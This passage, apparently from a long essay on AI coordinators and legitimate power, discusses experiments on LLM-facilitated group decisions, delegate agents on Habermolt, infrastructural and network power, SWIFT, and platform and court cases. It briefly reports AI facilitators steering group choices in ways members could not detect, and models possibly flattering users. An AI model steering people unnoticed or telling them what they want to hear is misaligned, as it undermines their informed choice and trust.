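A newer experiment had a better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Again, each member had some private information. GPT-5 monitored the chat and scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for a different candidate. It intervened only when a score was above 70 out of 100. It wasn't told the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best.

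Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups voted unanimously for the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 with it, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Members' word counts were about as unequal with the AI as without it.

Some of the improvement may have come from greater agreement rather than better information. A group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the AI were more likely to vote unanimously overall. When the AI wrote to members privately, groups did not reveal significantly more of the private facts about the best candidate, but they did just as well as groups that shared a facilitator.

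It isn't clear why GPT-5 improved decisions when GPT-4o hadn't. GPT-5 was a newer model and intervened when it seemed useful, while GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds. The task in the GPT-5 experiment was also easier in one respect, because the members did not all start out favouring the same wrong answer. Newer models have since superseded all those in these experiments, including the three that Parisi and colleagues tested in November 2025, and may steer groups more or less than they did.

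Córdova and colleagues' facilitator changed the outcome for far more groups than would be needed to shift a charity's share by a few points, and those groups were better off. So changing a group's decision is not wrong in itself. The charity study is harder to judge because there is no correct way to divide money between women's rights and the rainforest.

### Comparing AI influence with deliberative polls

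When there is no right answer, researchers can compare an AI's influence with that of a process people already consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, which Fishkin developed, randomly selected citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and then state their views again.

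Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk individually to one of six AI models. Most discussed policy, covering 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, while a control group talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so talking to a chatbot doesn't by itself explain the shift.

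The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the AI conversations left it about the same. A person in a deliberative poll has to deal with someone who disagrees, whereas the models, Hewitt and colleagues suggest, may be too ready to tell users what they want to hear.

The comparison can provide some reassurance about an AI's influence, but it can't show that the influence is legitimate. An AI might move people in the same direction as a poll for worse reasons. It might also give them better information than the poll did, in which case a different result would be an improvement. The polls aren't entirely neutral either, because experts choose what goes into the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues also studied individuals rather than groups making a decision. To apply this standard to the charity study, researchers would have to find out how people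 divide the money after longer, well-informed discussions.

### Agents that deliberate for people

In all these experiments, people took part in the discussion themselves. On Habermolt, a public website, delegate agents can take part for them. Each agent interviews its user and saves notes on their views. It can then join discussions on its own, where it writes an opinion for the user, ranks proposed group statements and sometimes writes one. A voting rule combines the rankings to choose a winning statement, and the result can change whenever an agent joins or a user corrects something. When *Habermolt* appeared, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

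The agents may not have represented their users very closely. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.649 for opinions written after an agent interviewed its user about the specific topic, but there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 independently written opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. Some of the apparent agreement among users may therefore come from the language models.

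Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and the website sends them a weekly email showing something the agent has done. But of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. Correcting an agent's notes also changes only what it writes in future, so a user who wants to change its past opinions has to find and edit each one.

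This is a problem for premise 3, which treats an outcome as people's own choice because they could have declined it. Habermolt's users can decline, and they have more opportunity to do so than a council that might get a single vote on a drought plan. But if hardly anyone checks what an agent has said, users leaving its opinions unchanged is weak evidence that they agree.

### Human facilitators steer too

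The charity study also weakens the argument from premise 2. A facilitator that only summarises and asks questions may fit the premise and still change where money goes. As with agenda control, this influence doesn't depend on intent. The groups also had little chance of noticing it, because each saw only its own conversation, while Parisi and colleagues found the shift by comparing many groups with and without a facilitator. This is one reason to audit facilitators from outside, since people can't decline an influence they can't detect.

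But members of a group without a facilitator still influence each other. Whoever writes first may frame the discussion, and a confident member may persuade two people who don't care much. When the facilitators moved money away from Global Fund for Women, they could have reduced this influence or added a bias of their own. The results don't show which division of the money the members would have endorsed after more thought.

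Human facilitators also choose whose point to repeat and when to suggest a compromise. If an AI moves decisions by 5 points and a typical professional moves them by 10, replacing the professional with the AI might reduce steering. The AI's influence could still be more worrying if the same model facilitates many groups. Suppose 1,000 groups each divide $1,000, and each has its own human facilitator who moves $55 towards or away from a charity. If the direction is random, most of these shifts cancel out, and the charity typically gains or loses about $1,700 in total. If a single AI model facilitates every group and always moves $55 away from the charity, the charity loses $55,000. The difference would be smaller if the human facilitators had all learned the same habits in training.

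None of these experiments compared AI with professional facilitators. Tessler and colleagues gave their human mediators some training, Alsobay and colleagues used untrained participants, and the other studies of group discussions had no human facilitators. Parisi and colleagues argue that having no facilitator is the realistic alternative for a five-minute meeting, since almost nobody would hire a professional for one. Comparing AI with no facilitator is reasonable for deciding whether an AI would help such a meeting, but not for deciding whether a city should use an AI instead of professionals to run a citizens' assembly.

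To find that out, researchers would need to have several professionals and several AI models each facilitate many groups deciding the same question. They could then measure how far each facilitator moved the decisions, and whether the professionals' effects cancelled out more than the models' did.

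## Infrastructural power and the cost of leaving

A city that dislikes how an AI ran its citizens' assembly can hire a professional facilitator for the next one. Replacing an AI coordinator is harder once other people have arranged their affairs around it. That difficulty gives whoever runs the coordinator a kind of power that researchers could not detect in an experiment on a single meeting.

### Reach without command

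The sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout a territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who could shout "off with his head" and be obeyed if the victim was nearby. Modern democracies have little despotic power but a lot of infrastructural power. Their leaders can't have anyone killed on a whim, but they can tax wages at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850.

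He sorted states by how much they have of each:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (the Soviet Union) |

If the reservoir AI were a state, it would belong with the democracies. It can't adopt a timetable unless the councils agree, but once they agree and connect their pumps, it can change the flow at every pump in the region within minutes. Under Premise 2, these changes would count as relaying a decision.

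The AI's reach need not give it any power of its own. In Mann's bureaucratic type, the state carries out decisions made by groups outside it, and three councils in firm control of the AI would be like those groups. But Mann also argued that groups that set up a central body become less able to control it, because it concentrates resources and can respond quickly. He added that infrastructurally strong states are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups, even where dominant groups keep them in check. So a smallholder whose pump the AI controls may have little protection, even if the councils can protect themselves well.

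Mann was writing about states, but he stressed that the techniques behind infrastructural power aren't exclusive to them. Scribes in Mesopotamian temple storehouses used early writing to record who owned what and who owed what to the community. By about 1000 BC, traders and village priests were using alphabets for their own purposes. Mann thought the state was distinctive in having central authority over a territory. General Motors, he wrote, "does not rule the territory around Detroit"; it rules only the assembly of cars and some of the life-chances of people connected with the company. This is a reasonable objection to treating every large company as a government, but it has less force when a coordinator allocates all the water in a valley.

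Later writers changed whose power the concept describes. In *Central banking and the infrastructural power of finance*, Braun (2020) studied the power that private banks gain when a public body governs through them, drawing on Mann's later description of infrastructural power as "a two-way street". The European Central Bank carries out monetary policy by trading in financial markets, including the market for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds and similar assets. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Commission proposed taxing repos. The central bank played a key part in defeating the tax, and Braun argues that it did so because harming the repo market would have made its own policy tools less effective.

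The councils could end up in the central bank's position. Carrying out their water policy through the AI lets them reach every farm, but it also gives them a reason to protect the AI's operator. A council that wanted to tax the operator, or limit its use of farm data, would have to consider whether the pumps would still run properly afterwards.

In *Towards an empowered 'Platform State'*, Cristofari and Gerbaudo (2025) apply the concept to digital platforms, which supply the profiles, identity checks and software that people use to deal with one another. They call this "ambient-making" power because a platform sets up the environment in which others act and determines who is connected to whom. This is part of how platforms govern. An AI coordinator could have this power over the farms that deal with one another through it, and it could have the power Braun describes over the councils.

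### Why people stay

Infrastructural power would matter less if people could easily go elsewhere. In *Network Power*, David Singh Grewal (2008) explains why they often can't. He defines a standard as a shared way of doing things that lets people connect, such as a language or a file format. Network power combines the idea that a standard becomes more valuable as more people use it with the idea that this can gradually eliminate the alternatives. For example, people around the world learn English without anyone having to order them to, because of who else speaks it.

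In *Network Power and Globalization* (2003), Grewal described many such choices as "only formally free", because the dominant standard has become the only effective option. Guzzini (2009), reviewing Grewal's book *Network Power*, explains that Grewal considers joining free, because people actively choose it, but not voluntary, because they would lose too much by staying out.

Suppose a coordinator's value to each user is its quality plus ten times its share of users. Coordinator A has a quality of 5, and coordinator B, which is better, has a quality of 8. If A's share is s and B has the rest, then:

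- Value of A: 5 + 10s
- Value of B: 8 + 10(1 − s) = 18 − 10s

A is worth more than B when 5 + 10s > 18 − 10s, which is true when s, A's share of users, is above 65%. Above that share, A keeps its users even though it is worse.

| A's share | Value of A | Value of B | What one user gains by leaving A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 65% | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 13 | 10 | −3 |
| 100% | 15 | 8 | −7 |

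If everyone uses A, each person gets 15. If everyone used B, each would get 18, but someone who moves alone gets 8. The exit cost, meaning what a person loses by leaving while others stay, is therefore 7. It also measures how much worse A's operator could treat people without anyone gaining by leaving alone. For example, the operator could charge every user a fee worth almost 7, or let the quality fall from 5 to just above −2.

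Users could escape by moving together. If more than 35% of them moved at once, A's share would fall below 65% and the rest would have reason to follow. But the first movers might lose out initially. A group of 40%, for example, would get only 12 each until others joined. Grewal makes a similar point about languages, which people abandon one by one, whereas reviving Hebrew took a collective political commitment. He concludes that organised public authority is the only real counterweight to network power.

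Nobody in this example intended to trap anyone, and with 1,000 users, one person's move changes the value of each coordinator by only 0.01. Grewal still calls the combined effect a form of power, one that needs no commander and is compatible with everyone's consent. He thinks English, for example, may have passed a "threshold of inevitability", after which it would remain the world's common language even if the United States disappeared. But if power is an ability to shape other people's prospects or options, somebody has to have that ability, and it is hard to say who has it in the case of English. Learning English is a heavier burden for some people than for others, which may be a good reason for governments to pay for lessons, but no one can start charging people to speak it or change its grammar overnight.

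A company that owns a dominant product can do the equivalent. Grewal's example is Microsoft, whose managers gained a great deal of power over people's daily activities without anyone voting for them. He says that whoever controls a dominant standard has such power, whether or not they meant to acquire it. He is right, even on the ordinary definition of power, because the users' separate choices create an exit cost that the operator can exploit. A's operator can take almost 7 from each user, even if it never does so and never planned to be in that position.

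### The reservoir after ten years

At first, only the three councils use the reservoir AI. If that AI is coordinator A and the better coordinator, B, becomes available, the councils can agree at a single meeting to switch, and each gets 18.

Now suppose that farms plan their planting around the AI's forecasts, insurers price drought cover using its records of who saved water, and manufacturers sell pumps that respond only to its signals. If the AI has 100 users who all count equally, the three councils are 3% of them, so even if they all leave together, each gets 8 + 0.3 = 8.3 instead of 15. They still have the formal right to dismiss the AI by a unanimous vote, but using that right would now leave them much worse off, so their continued use of the AI is weaker evidence of consent. This could happen without any change in what the AI is allowed to do.

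The formula may understate the AI's hold, because it assumes people compare their options. Guzzini objects that Grewal treats action as choice and neglects habit. An engineer who has followed the AI's timetable for ten years may never check whether there is a better one.

People can also become dependent on a coordinator's categories. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that large-scale coordination requires compressing complex social relationships into simpler representations, such as prices and official statistics, and that AI models are a new way of producing them. If insurers have written their policies around the AI's definition of a litre saved, a new coordinator will have to adopt that definition or persuade them to rewrite the policies. The essay also points out that statistical models perform better in common situations at the expense of rare ones, and may give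 no sign when a case is beyond what they can handle. A farm with an unusual crop might therefore get poor treatment from a system that almost everyone else has good reason to keep.

### How a messaging network became a means of exclusion

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, relays payment instructions between banks. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces its history. In the early 1970s banks sent these instructions by slow and insecure telegram and telex. A large New York bank, later renamed Citibank, was developing its own messaging system, and its competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. A small group of European and American banks therefore founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries.

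Regulators unintentionally increased this dependence. After SWIFT refused to admit the French postal service, the European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network. More institutions joined as a result, and as more banks used the network, each became less likely to leave.

Farrell and Newman use "weaponised interdependence" to describe a state coercing others through a network they depend on. A state with authority over a central hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying it was only a carrier, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get the data. SWIFT found the subpoenas especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia.

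A state can also cut others off from a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions relied on SWIFT. In January 2012, an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance a nuclear weapons programme, and in February a US Senate committee adopted wording that would have allowed sanctions against it. The European Union banned messaging services for the targeted institutions in March, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. SWIFT's chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". Restoring access became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear negotiations.

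A defender of coordinators could fairly say that SWIFT did not rule anyone. Governments gave the order, and many people would think they had good reason to. But the order was effective because nearly all major financial institutions used the same network. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the European Union had only been able to close their own markets, Iran could easily have turned to other financial partners. So a coordinator that only relays messages can still make it much easier for somebody else to govern. In a dispute over taxes, a regional government could order the reservoir AI's operator to shut off one district's pumps. Without the AI, the government would have to send people to every pump.

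A state can use this power only if it has legal or physical control of the hub and institutions at home that allow it to use that control. The United States had a similar position over the big internet companies, but mostly used it to gather information, partly because it had committed itself to keeping online commerce free of government control. Agreement between allies can matter too, but in 2018 SWIFT again removed key Iranian banks under the threat of American sanctions, even though the European Union had not followed the United States out of the nuclear deal.

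### Dependence on AI infrastructure

The operator of the reservoir AI would probably rent computing power, and perhaps the AI model itself, from a much larger company. The operator would then itself find it hard to switch suppliers, and the councils would depend on a company they had no contract with.

Tan and Thelen (2026), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, describe the few dominant firms whose cloud businesses power AI's advance as a "choke point" in the whole economy. An article in The Nation (2025) says that cloud providers make switching unnecessarily difficult and that concentration raises the risk of widespread system failure. It also says that high start-up costs make concentration very likely but not inevitable.

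Governments are also in this position. oiip's *Infrastructural Capture* argues that the United States increasingly performs core executive functions through private digital systems, which affect what the state can know, decide and carry out. This is Braun's two-way street on a larger scale. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) goes further and claims that a coalition of American technology companies and the federal government has shown that it can subdue nearly every organisation and nation that relies on AI. The history of SWIFT supports a narrower claim, that a threat to cut off access works only where law and politics allow someone to carry it out.

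Regulation may miss this kind of dependence while it is forming. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) observe that the European Union's AI Act classifies systems by the context in which people use them, which leaves control of the underlying infrastructure relatively unexamined. The reservoir AI would schedule pumps in its tenth year just as it did in its first, so a classification based on use might not reflect that the councils could no longer replace it in an afternoon.

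### Lowering the exit cost

Interoperability lets users of one system deal with users of another, so they lose less by leaving. If it is complete, everyone gets the full network benefit of 10 whichever coordinator they use. A is then worth 15 and B is worth 18, so A's users switch to B.

Partial interoperability also helps. Suppose half the benefit of dealing with another user remains when the two use different coordinators. A then needs a share above 80%, instead of 65%, to keep its users. If everyone uses A, a person who leaves alone gets 8 + 5 = 13, so the exit cost falls from 7 to 2, and A's operator loses most of its power even though nobody has left. If more than 70% of the benefit remains, A can't keep its users, whatever its share.

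Grewal proposes making standards more compatible with alternatives, easier to join and easier to revise, as Global South Studies' *Network Power* explains. These changes can have different effects. The 1997 ruling made SWIFT easier to join but no easier to do without, and its power over the banks grew.

Interoperability can also shift power to whoever runs the shared system. SWIFT let thousands of banks deal with one another by becoming the hub they all used. In the reservoir case, the districts share one main pipe, so two competing coordinators would still need a single timetable. Each district could have its own agent bargain for turns, but someone would have to keep the shared record. A published protocol that anyone can run would be safer than a central service because no one would control it, just as no one controls English.

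Data portability, the right to take one's records to another provider, reduces a different part of the cost. Suppose leaving A costs a farm another 2 because a new coordinator has no record of the farm's past savings and its insurer raises the premium. The exit cost is then 9. Portability removes the 2, but the farm still loses 7 because everyone else is using A.

Public ownership changes who can exploit the difficulty of leaving, but doesn't reduce it. If the councils owned the AI, residents could vote out anyone who used it to overcharge them. But SWIFT's users own it, and that didn't protect it from governments. A public owner may also be the one that wants to cut someone off. Cristofari and Gerbaudo see digital platforms as a chance for states to regain lost capacity, and acknowledge that this is leading to new forms of control and surveillance.

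Another reply is that people will depend on the coordinator, but that this doesn't mean it dominates them. Everyone in a town needs water, but it would be strange to say that the water company rules the town if the law fixes its prices and requires it to supply every household. The households can't leave, but the company can't take advantage of that. Similarly, a rule that held A's quality at 5 and banned fees would leave the exit cost at 7 while preventing the operator from exploiting it. The users would still miss out on the extra 3 they could get from B, but because of inertia rather than domination. Mann's democracies fit this reply too, because they can reach almost everyone while voters, courts and organised groups restrain them.

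The reply works as long as the rules hold. SWIFT kept its records from governments through the 1990s but gave them up after the September 11 attacks, and Farrell and Newman note that new threats can change the institutions that restrain a state. When that happens, people who can't leave have to accept whatever replaces the old rules. The councils could prepare by keeping a manual pumping timetable and running the reservoir on it for one week each year. They would lose some efficiency that week, but they would know they could supply their hospitals without the AI.

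## Platforms that govern by connecting people

People who stay with a coordinator deal with one another through it, and whoever designs it can shape those dealings without giving orders or raising fees. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) calls this "intermediary power" and argues that those who hold it often govern.

### Power over, between and through people

An algorithmic intermediary, in Lazar's sense, is software that people use to deal with one another and that adapts to what they do. Examples include social networks, online marketplaces, search engines and email services that filter messages. A program that advises a judge on bail is not an intermediary, because the judge and the defendant don't deal with each other through it. The reservoir AI is an intermediary, because the three councils use it to share information, make offers and settle their timetable.

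The designers of an intermediary have power over its users. A marketplace can ruin a seller by moving her down the search results or closing her account. Designers can also make particular actions impossible. In Meta's virtual world, Horizon Worlds, a boundary around each avatar stops other users from groping it, so Meta needs no rule against groping. Search engines and chatbots influence what people believe and want, because people learn about the world through them.

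Intermediaries also affect the power that users have over one another. Lazar thinks other users cause many, perhaps most, of the harms that people blame on "the algorithm". An intermediary lets these users reach strangers whom they deceive or harass, and often rewards them with attention for doing so. In *Algorithms and the justification of power*, a report on one of Lazar's seminars, MacInnes worries that ordinary people may threaten individual freedom in this way as much as governments or companies do.

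Even a coordinator with no interests of its own could have this effect. If the reservoir AI showed every council its neighbours' hourly meter readings, a large district could use them to pressure a small one. Showing only monthly totals would give the large district less information to use in this way.

Over the years, such effects can change a whole society. Lazar's examples include political debate, friendship, dating, and markets that companies now design around their own interests. The results are often not what the designers intended. Suppose the reservoir AI usually connects the districts' engineers, because engineers answer its messages fastest. After ten years, the engineers may be settling questions that councillors used to settle, although nobody decided that they should.

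### Iago with a billion users

Lazar contrasts intermediary power with extrinsic power, which shapes people's dealings from outside. He compares extrinsic power to the banks of a river, and intermediary power to the bonds that hold the water's molecules together. Under a law against fraud, which is extrinsic, two traders can still negotiate however they like, and can even break the law if they are willing to risk the penalty. A trading website has intermediary power over them, since they can make only the kinds of offer it supports and can refuse something only if its designers included a way to do so.

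Matchmakers, brokers and negotiators had intermediary power long before software existed. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago moves between the other characters, learns what they fear and adjusts his stories to suit, but he can do this to only a few people at a time. Languages and marriage laws shape the relationships of millions, but nobody can adjust them daily to suit each person.

According to Lazar, algorithmic intermediaries are as flexible as Iago and have the reach of a language. Aladdin, an investment platform run by the asset manager BlackRock, handles some $22 trillion of assets. When Mark Zuckerberg decided to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts, Facebook could change its News Feed for everyone without relying on anyone's willingness to comply.

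This combination makes it easier to say who is responsible. People can find out which company runs a social network and demand that it change a rule, which they can't do with a language because nobody runs it. Lazar warns against imagining the designers as puppeteers, since they can't foresee every effect of a change. Still, they can watch what happens and change the rule again.

The designers may not make every decision. Lazar says that an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions affect people in ways that its designers and operators can't foresee and control. One of his examples is the first set of principles that Anthropic used to train Claude. The principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, were not ranked, and left the model to work out how to apply them. The reservoir AI would be in a similar position if its operator told it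 to treat the districts fairly without defining fairness. Lazar doesn't conclude that such a system is morally responsible, which leaves the people who built and deployed it to answer for its decisions.

### Pre-Emptopolis

Pre-emptive governance makes unwanted actions impossible or hard instead of forbidding and punishing them. Lazar also includes creating options that designers want people to use, and adjusting how easy each option is for each user. For example, a website might show a prominent "cancel" button only to customers who are unlikely to press it, based on their history.

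To isolate this kind of power, Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online world run by a single set of algorithmic intermediaries, where most residents spend most of their time. Residents can't assault each other, because the software won't carry out the attempt, and they can't steal each other's virtual property. AI models read every message and block any that break the designers' norms. The designers never command, threaten or punish anyone, because nobody can do anything the designers would want to punish.

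Most theories of authority are about commands or coercion. John Rawls asked when a state may coerce its citizens, and Raz asked when people have reason to obey. Lazar argues that authority must involve more than this, because the question of authority clearly arises in Pre-Emptopolis, where residents are neither commanded nor coerced. Somebody decided which messages the residents could send, and the residents can ask what gave that person the right. Lazar thinks the designers' claim to such a right would be very doubtful if they worked for a private company that ran the place for profit.

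Lazar concludes that authority is the right to govern, and that commanding people is only one way of governing them. To govern is to settle the norms of an institution or community, put them into practice and, if necessary, enforce them. If somebody has the right to govern, the people subject to that authority have a duty not to resist it, though he adds that this doesn't rule out resisting a particular decision. Premise 1 would then be too narrow, because it would exempt the designers of Pre-Emptopolis.

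Lazar argues that authority must come from the community subject to it, through democratic procedures, so good results would not be enough to justify the designers' power. People disagree deeply about right and wrong, and often about the facts. Lazar holds that someone who settles these disputes for others without their authorisation fails to treat them as equals and deprives them of a say in the terms on which they live together. A ruler will also make mistakes that harm other people, who have less of a complaint if they authorised him to take that risk.

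The drought example shows what pre-emption changes. Suppose the councils replace their deposits with valves that close when a district has used its allowance. Either method gets the districts to save water. Now a warehouse in the north catches fire, and the water the district was going to save is worth 10 units to it instead of 2. Under the deposit scheme, the northern council uses the water. It gains 10, loses the 1 unit it would have gained from its own saving and forfeits its deposit of 2, for a net gain of 7. With the valves, the council can't break the rule and accept the penalty. It gets the water only if the system's designers provided for fires or the AI makes an exception.

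### Does the argument work?

Pre-Emptopolis differs from ordinary life in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference makes people question its designers' right to govern. The programmers of an online chess program choose rules and enforce them perfectly by making illegal moves impossible, but nobody questions their right to govern. Players want those rules, can close the program whenever they like and have little at stake. Pre-Emptopolis may trouble people because its residents spend their lives there and would lose a great deal by leaving.

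Lazar can reply that the chess company does govern but can easily show that it has the right to. He allows that people sometimes have authority over a domain of their own, where they may decide as they like. A dinner host, for example, can tell guests where to sit. On this reading, governing raises the question of authority, and the stakes and the difficulty of leaving determine how hard that question is to answer. This position is sensible, but it makes the difficulty of leaving matter more than the thought experiment suggests.

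A defender of the older theories could also say that those theories already cover Pre-Emptopolis. Prison walls confine people without threats or orders, yet hardly anyone thinks a state may lock people up without justification. If physically preventing an action counts as force, the idea of authority as a liberty to issue directives and enforce them needs only a small extension.

This objection works for attempts that the software blocks, but less well for options that the designers never provide. Suppose the reservoir AI accepts offers to buy spare water only from single districts, so two districts can't make a joint offer. Two small districts that together could have outbid a large one will lose every time, and whoever designed the offer form has decided how the market works. Lazar's definition covers that decision, but the comparison with a prison doesn't, because nobody has been locked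 up.

### Starting from the people who are governed

The philosopher Renée Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees that the designers of intermediaries govern but thinks Lazar is wrong to start by asking what gives rulers the right to rule. She would start with the people they rule and ask what options those people need to avoid oppression. Feminist philosophers such as Susan Okin and Iris Marion Young took this approach to families, markets and other institutions in which power often belongs to nobody in particular. When many people's separate actions combine to leave a group exploited or powerless, Jørgensen considers the result unjust even if no one is ruling without the right to do so.

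This matters for a coordinator that does exactly what its users ask. Suppose each farm in the valley will share equipment only with farms it has dealt with before. An AI that respected these preferences would leave newcomers without partners. The newcomers would still have a complaint even if the councils had given the AI's operator all the authority they could.

Jørgensen also objects that Lazar exaggerates the difference between software and law. He says that law has to be public to work and that people can always disobey it. She replies that law often pre-empts disobedience too. Well into the 1880s, the doctrine of coverture kept married women in the United States from holding property in their own names by defining a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person. No law had to punish a wife for owning a house, because legally she couldn't own one. Jørgensen adds that women there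 could not have credit in their own names until 1974.

Jørgensen instead distinguishes options that exist only because a social practice creates them, which she calls "formally social options". Two people can't marry unless their society has marriage, and nobody can score a touchdown outside a game of American football. Whoever controls the practice can withhold these options completely, whether through law or software.

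Generic options, such as speaking or selling things, are harder to suppress because people find other ways to exercise them. During protests in China in 2022, people who could not safely criticise the government held up blank sheets of paper. Others got past online filters by repeatedly posting the characters for "good", "yes" and "correct".

This distinction is more useful for judging a coordinator than the one between law and software. The reservoir AI can't stop two councils from talking, because they can telephone each other. But if insurers accept only water savings that the AI has recorded, a recorded saving is a formally social option, and a farm whose savings don't fit the AI's definition has no other way to have them recorded. A coordinator can pre-empt most completely where it creates the options itself, as with reputation scores, verified identities or an official finding that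 a group has reached agreement.

Jørgensen concludes that people should have appropriate influence over the rules that govern them, and that finding a suitable ruler isn't enough. She borrows the philosopher Quill Kukla's idea that residents have a right to act upon their city as well as within it. Lazar could accept most of this, since he also wants the governed to be able to limit and challenge their rulers.

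### Does everyone govern?

If governing means settling, implementing and enforcing norms, then the secretary of a book club governs. Jørgensen's concept is even broader, because she thinks governance can occur when no particular agent is doing it. A concept this broad could make the question of authority seem trivial, because it would cover roles that nobody would hold an election to fill, such as running a mailing list.

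Governing includes settling rules, implementing them and enforcing them, and different parties can do each part. When the councils vote to rotate the night turn and the AI sends out reminders, the councils settle the rule and the AI only helps implement it. If the AI selects a timetable by its own criteria, it also helps settle the rule. If it holds the deposits, it enforces a rule. A program that carries messages without selecting or altering them does very little governing, and Lazar says such "pipes" are not his main concern.

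Someone who does only one part of the work needs a more limited justification. An official who reads water meters needs permission from the councils, but not a mandate to make water policy. The same is true of an AI, as long as it does nothing more than read the meters.

A defender of premise 3 might say that people authorise an intermediary by using it. As MacInnes reports, Lazar replies that many people can no longer reasonably do without these systems. He also points out that people who avoid a social network still live with its effects on politics, and their consent can't be inferred from other people's use of it.

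### The mere intermediary in court

Companies have practical reasons to say that they only connect people. In a 2010 article, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued that the word "platform" helped companies such as YouTube appear open and neutral to users, advertisers and lawmakers at the same time. The word ordinarily means a flat surface that supports whoever stands on it. Lazar quotes a later description by Gillespie, in which platforms do more than bring people together and end up "completely structuring every aspect of the exchange".

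Courts have had to decide when a company is more than an intermediary. They were interpreting statutes rather than theories of authority, but they still had to work out which kinds of influence mattered.

In 2014 an association of taxi drivers in Barcelona sued Uber, whose non-professional drivers carried passengers without the licences that local rules required. Uber's defence depended on being an online service that connected people, because EU law limits the restrictions that member states can place on such services. In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle a separate service from driving the passenger, but found that Uber did more than connect people.

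Uber selected the drivers and supplied an app without which they would not have offered rides. It also had "decisive influence" over their working conditions. It set at least the maximum fare and collected the passenger's payment before giving the driver a share. It had some control over the vehicles and the drivers' conduct, which could lead it to exclude drivers. The court classified the whole service as transport, which left member states free to regulate it.

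Airbnb had more success with a similar defence. A French tourism association complained that the company was acting as an estate agent without a licence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-390/18 Airbnb Ireland* (2019) treats it as an online intermediary, and explains the contrast with Uber:

| | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Set at least the maximum fare | No evidence that it set or capped rents |
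| Who takes part | Selected drivers and could exclude them | No decisive influence over the selection of hosts or homes |
| Alternatives | Drivers and passengers depended on the app | Hosts and guests had many other channels |
| Legal category | Transport service | Online intermediary service |

Airbnb also offered hosts a tool that estimated a suitable rent from market averages on the site. Hosts could choose whether to use it (Van Cleynenbreugel, 2020). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the court thought that extras such as this tool and the user rating system did not change the nature of Airbnb's main service.

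Airbnb can have power over hosts despite the ruling. A host can choose her own rent and still get no bookings because her flat appears on the tenth page of results. France's failure to notify the European Commission of its licensing law also helped Airbnb by allowing it to resist the law's application.

The court's Advocate General, who advised it on the case, had suggested looking at whatever matters most in each market. In city transport, that included price, availability, quality and safety. For short stays, it was mainly the location and standard of the accommodation. His approach suits AI coordinators better than a fixed list of factors would. In the reservoir example, the councils care most about who gets the night turn and how much water each must save. A court that followed his approach would ask who decides those things, even if the AI never set a price.

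### Software that recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2022 ProPublica reported that legal experts were concerned the software could lead to cartel-like behaviour, and in 2024 the federal government sued. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two of the company's products used private data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and projected occupancy. The government alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information and to align prices by using the software. It also alleged that rules in the software, called guardrails, tended to push rents above the competitive level.

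A hypothetical example shows what landlords could gain from a coordinator. Landlords A and B compete for 100 tenants, and each can charge $1,000 or $1,200 a month. If they charge the same rent, each gets 50 tenants. If one is cheaper, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Their monthly incomes are then as follows, with A's first:

| | B charges $1,200 | B charges $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $1,200 | $60,000, $60,000 | $24,000, $80,000 |
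| A charges $1,000 | $80,000, $24,000 | $50,000, $50,000 |

Each landlord earns more by charging $1,000, whatever the other does, so the two face a collective action problem. If a coordinator solved it, each would earn another $10,000 a month, and their tenants would pay the extra $20,000.

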